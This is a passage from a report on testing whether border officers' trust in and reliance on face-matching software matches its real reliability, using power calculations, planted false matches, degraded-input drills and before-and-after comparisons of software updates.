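The ratio between the two effects also depends on how large the changes were. A difference of 0.2 in trust may be more than enough if the robust model is right 95% of the time and the fragile one 94%, but it is far too little if the fragile one is right only 56% of the time. Asking officers how many of the next 100 matches will be right makes this easier to judge. If the true figures are 95 and 56 but officers' estimates for the two models differ by only 5, their estimates reflect about an eighth of the real difference.

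If trust scores vary as much as they did in the Facewise experiment, a study would need about 60 officers for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.8 effect of presentation, and about 950 for the same chance of detecting the 0.2 effect of reliability. A study with 150 officers would probably find an effect of presentation but no significant effect of reliability, even if there was one. The agency should therefore publish the confidence intervals and how often each group accepted wrong matches.

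### Tests during real work

A controlled experiment shows what can influence trust, but officers may behave differently on an ordinary shift. Agencies can study behaviour on the job with planted test items, drills and records of how officers respond when the system changes. These methods measure reliance more directly than trust, and officers who rely on wrong results can let impostors through.

#### Planted test items

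Airport baggage-screening software already inserts a picture of a threat, such as a gun, into the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. A border agency could similarly insert false matches into the lists that officers review on a computer. To run such a test at a staffed gate, the agency would need actors carrying the documents of people who look like them.

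Suppose an officer checks 400 travellers a shift, and the agency plants two false matches in each shift. After 20 shifts she has seen 40 of them. If she accepted 8, her error rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 35%. That estimate is precise enough to detect a serious problem, but not to rank her against a colleague who accepted 10.

The agency should also plant correct matches that look doubtful, such as a traveller who has grown a beard. Otherwise, an officer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. In data from an experiment where 244 people judged art with an AI's help, those who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (Liu, 2026, *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*).

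Officers may learn to recognise the tests, for example if an inserted photograph is slightly sharper than the rest or the same actor comes through twice in a month. An officer who catches nearly all the planted errors may therefore still miss real ones. Varying the actors and image quality helps, as does asking officers afterwards which cases they suspected. Planting errors too often can also make officers more watchful than usual.

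Planted items also cover only the failures someone has thought of. If the software mixes up people who wear a certain kind of headscarf but nobody knows this, the planted items will not include that case.

#### Drills with degraded inputs

In a drill, the agency makes the software's inputs worse and watches how officers adapt. It might dim the lights, blur the camera or load older photographs. Legal tests of human oversight could use the same method to check whether people notice a fault and intervene.

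Liu proposes measuring how much of people's performance survives when AI advice becomes unreliable, and how quickly it recovers. One demonstration used an earlier experiment in which 100 people made 30 chess decisions with an AI's help. For one group, the share of good advice fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth decision. The share of good moves this group finally chose changed as follows:

| Decisions | Good moves |
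|---|---|
| 11 to 20 | 69.6% |
| 21 to 25 | 20.8% |
| 26 to 30 | 32.8% |

People's first choices, made before they saw the AI's advice, showed no comparable drop, so the loss came from following the AI. People had begun to adapt by the last five decisions, but only about 8% of those with a usable baseline had regained at least 90% of their earlier performance. A questionnaire given before the drop could not have shown how badly they would cope with it.

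The agency needs to know how officers perform in the same conditions without the software. An officer who makes many mistakes in dim light may be following bad advice, or she may find the faces hard to see. In another dataset Liu analyzed, about trip planning, most of the apparent effect of harder tasks was already present in people's answers before they saw any advice.

Drills mostly test sudden, obvious faults. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% is hard to miss, but a fall from 99% to 98% doubles the number of errors and might go unnoticed for months. An officer checking 400 travellers a shift would get about eight wrong results instead of four, and might recognise none of them. Officers also usually know they are in a drill. Introducing a fault without warning would be more realistic, but an agency can't safely do that at a working border.

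#### Tracking reliance after failures and updates

Software updates allow a version of the warranted-trust test in real conditions. Suppose tests show that an update has made the software worse with photographs more than eight years old and left it unchanged with newer ones. The agency tells officers about the problem, then compares how often they accept matches before and after. There are several possible results:

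- Officers accept fewer matches with old photographs and the same share of others, so their reliance has followed the change.
- They accept fewer matches of every kind, which suggests that the notice made them generally suspicious.
- They accept as many as before, which may mean that they ignored the notice, forgot it or had no time to act on it.

The screen should stay the same during this period, because a new design could change officers' behaviour by itself. The agency could install the update at half of its gates first and compare them with the rest, because users' impressions can drift even when nothing has changed. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) gave people systems whose accuracy stayed constant. Participants thought that a system for detecting objects in images was getting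 worse and that one for classifying text was getting better.

After the agency discovers that an impostor got through, it can use the same records to check whether officers become more careful with similar cases, and for how long. If they are careful for a week and then return to their old habits, the agency may need a permanent warning on the screen. The agency should leave out of this analysis any officers who have to stop everyone the software flags, since their reliance on it can't change with their trust.

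Researchers have little evidence about how users' trust changes over months or years. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for long-term studies of whether trust moves towards a system's actual reliability. It also suggests testing whether reliability figures from measured performance would calibrate trust better than an AI agent's own stated confidence.

None of these methods work for very rare failures. An officer who checks 400 travellers on each of 200 shifts sees 80,000 people a year. If the software fails badly once in a million cases, she will meet such a failure about once every twelve years, and probably won't recognise it. Her trust can reflect that failure only if someone else finds it by testing the software and tells her.
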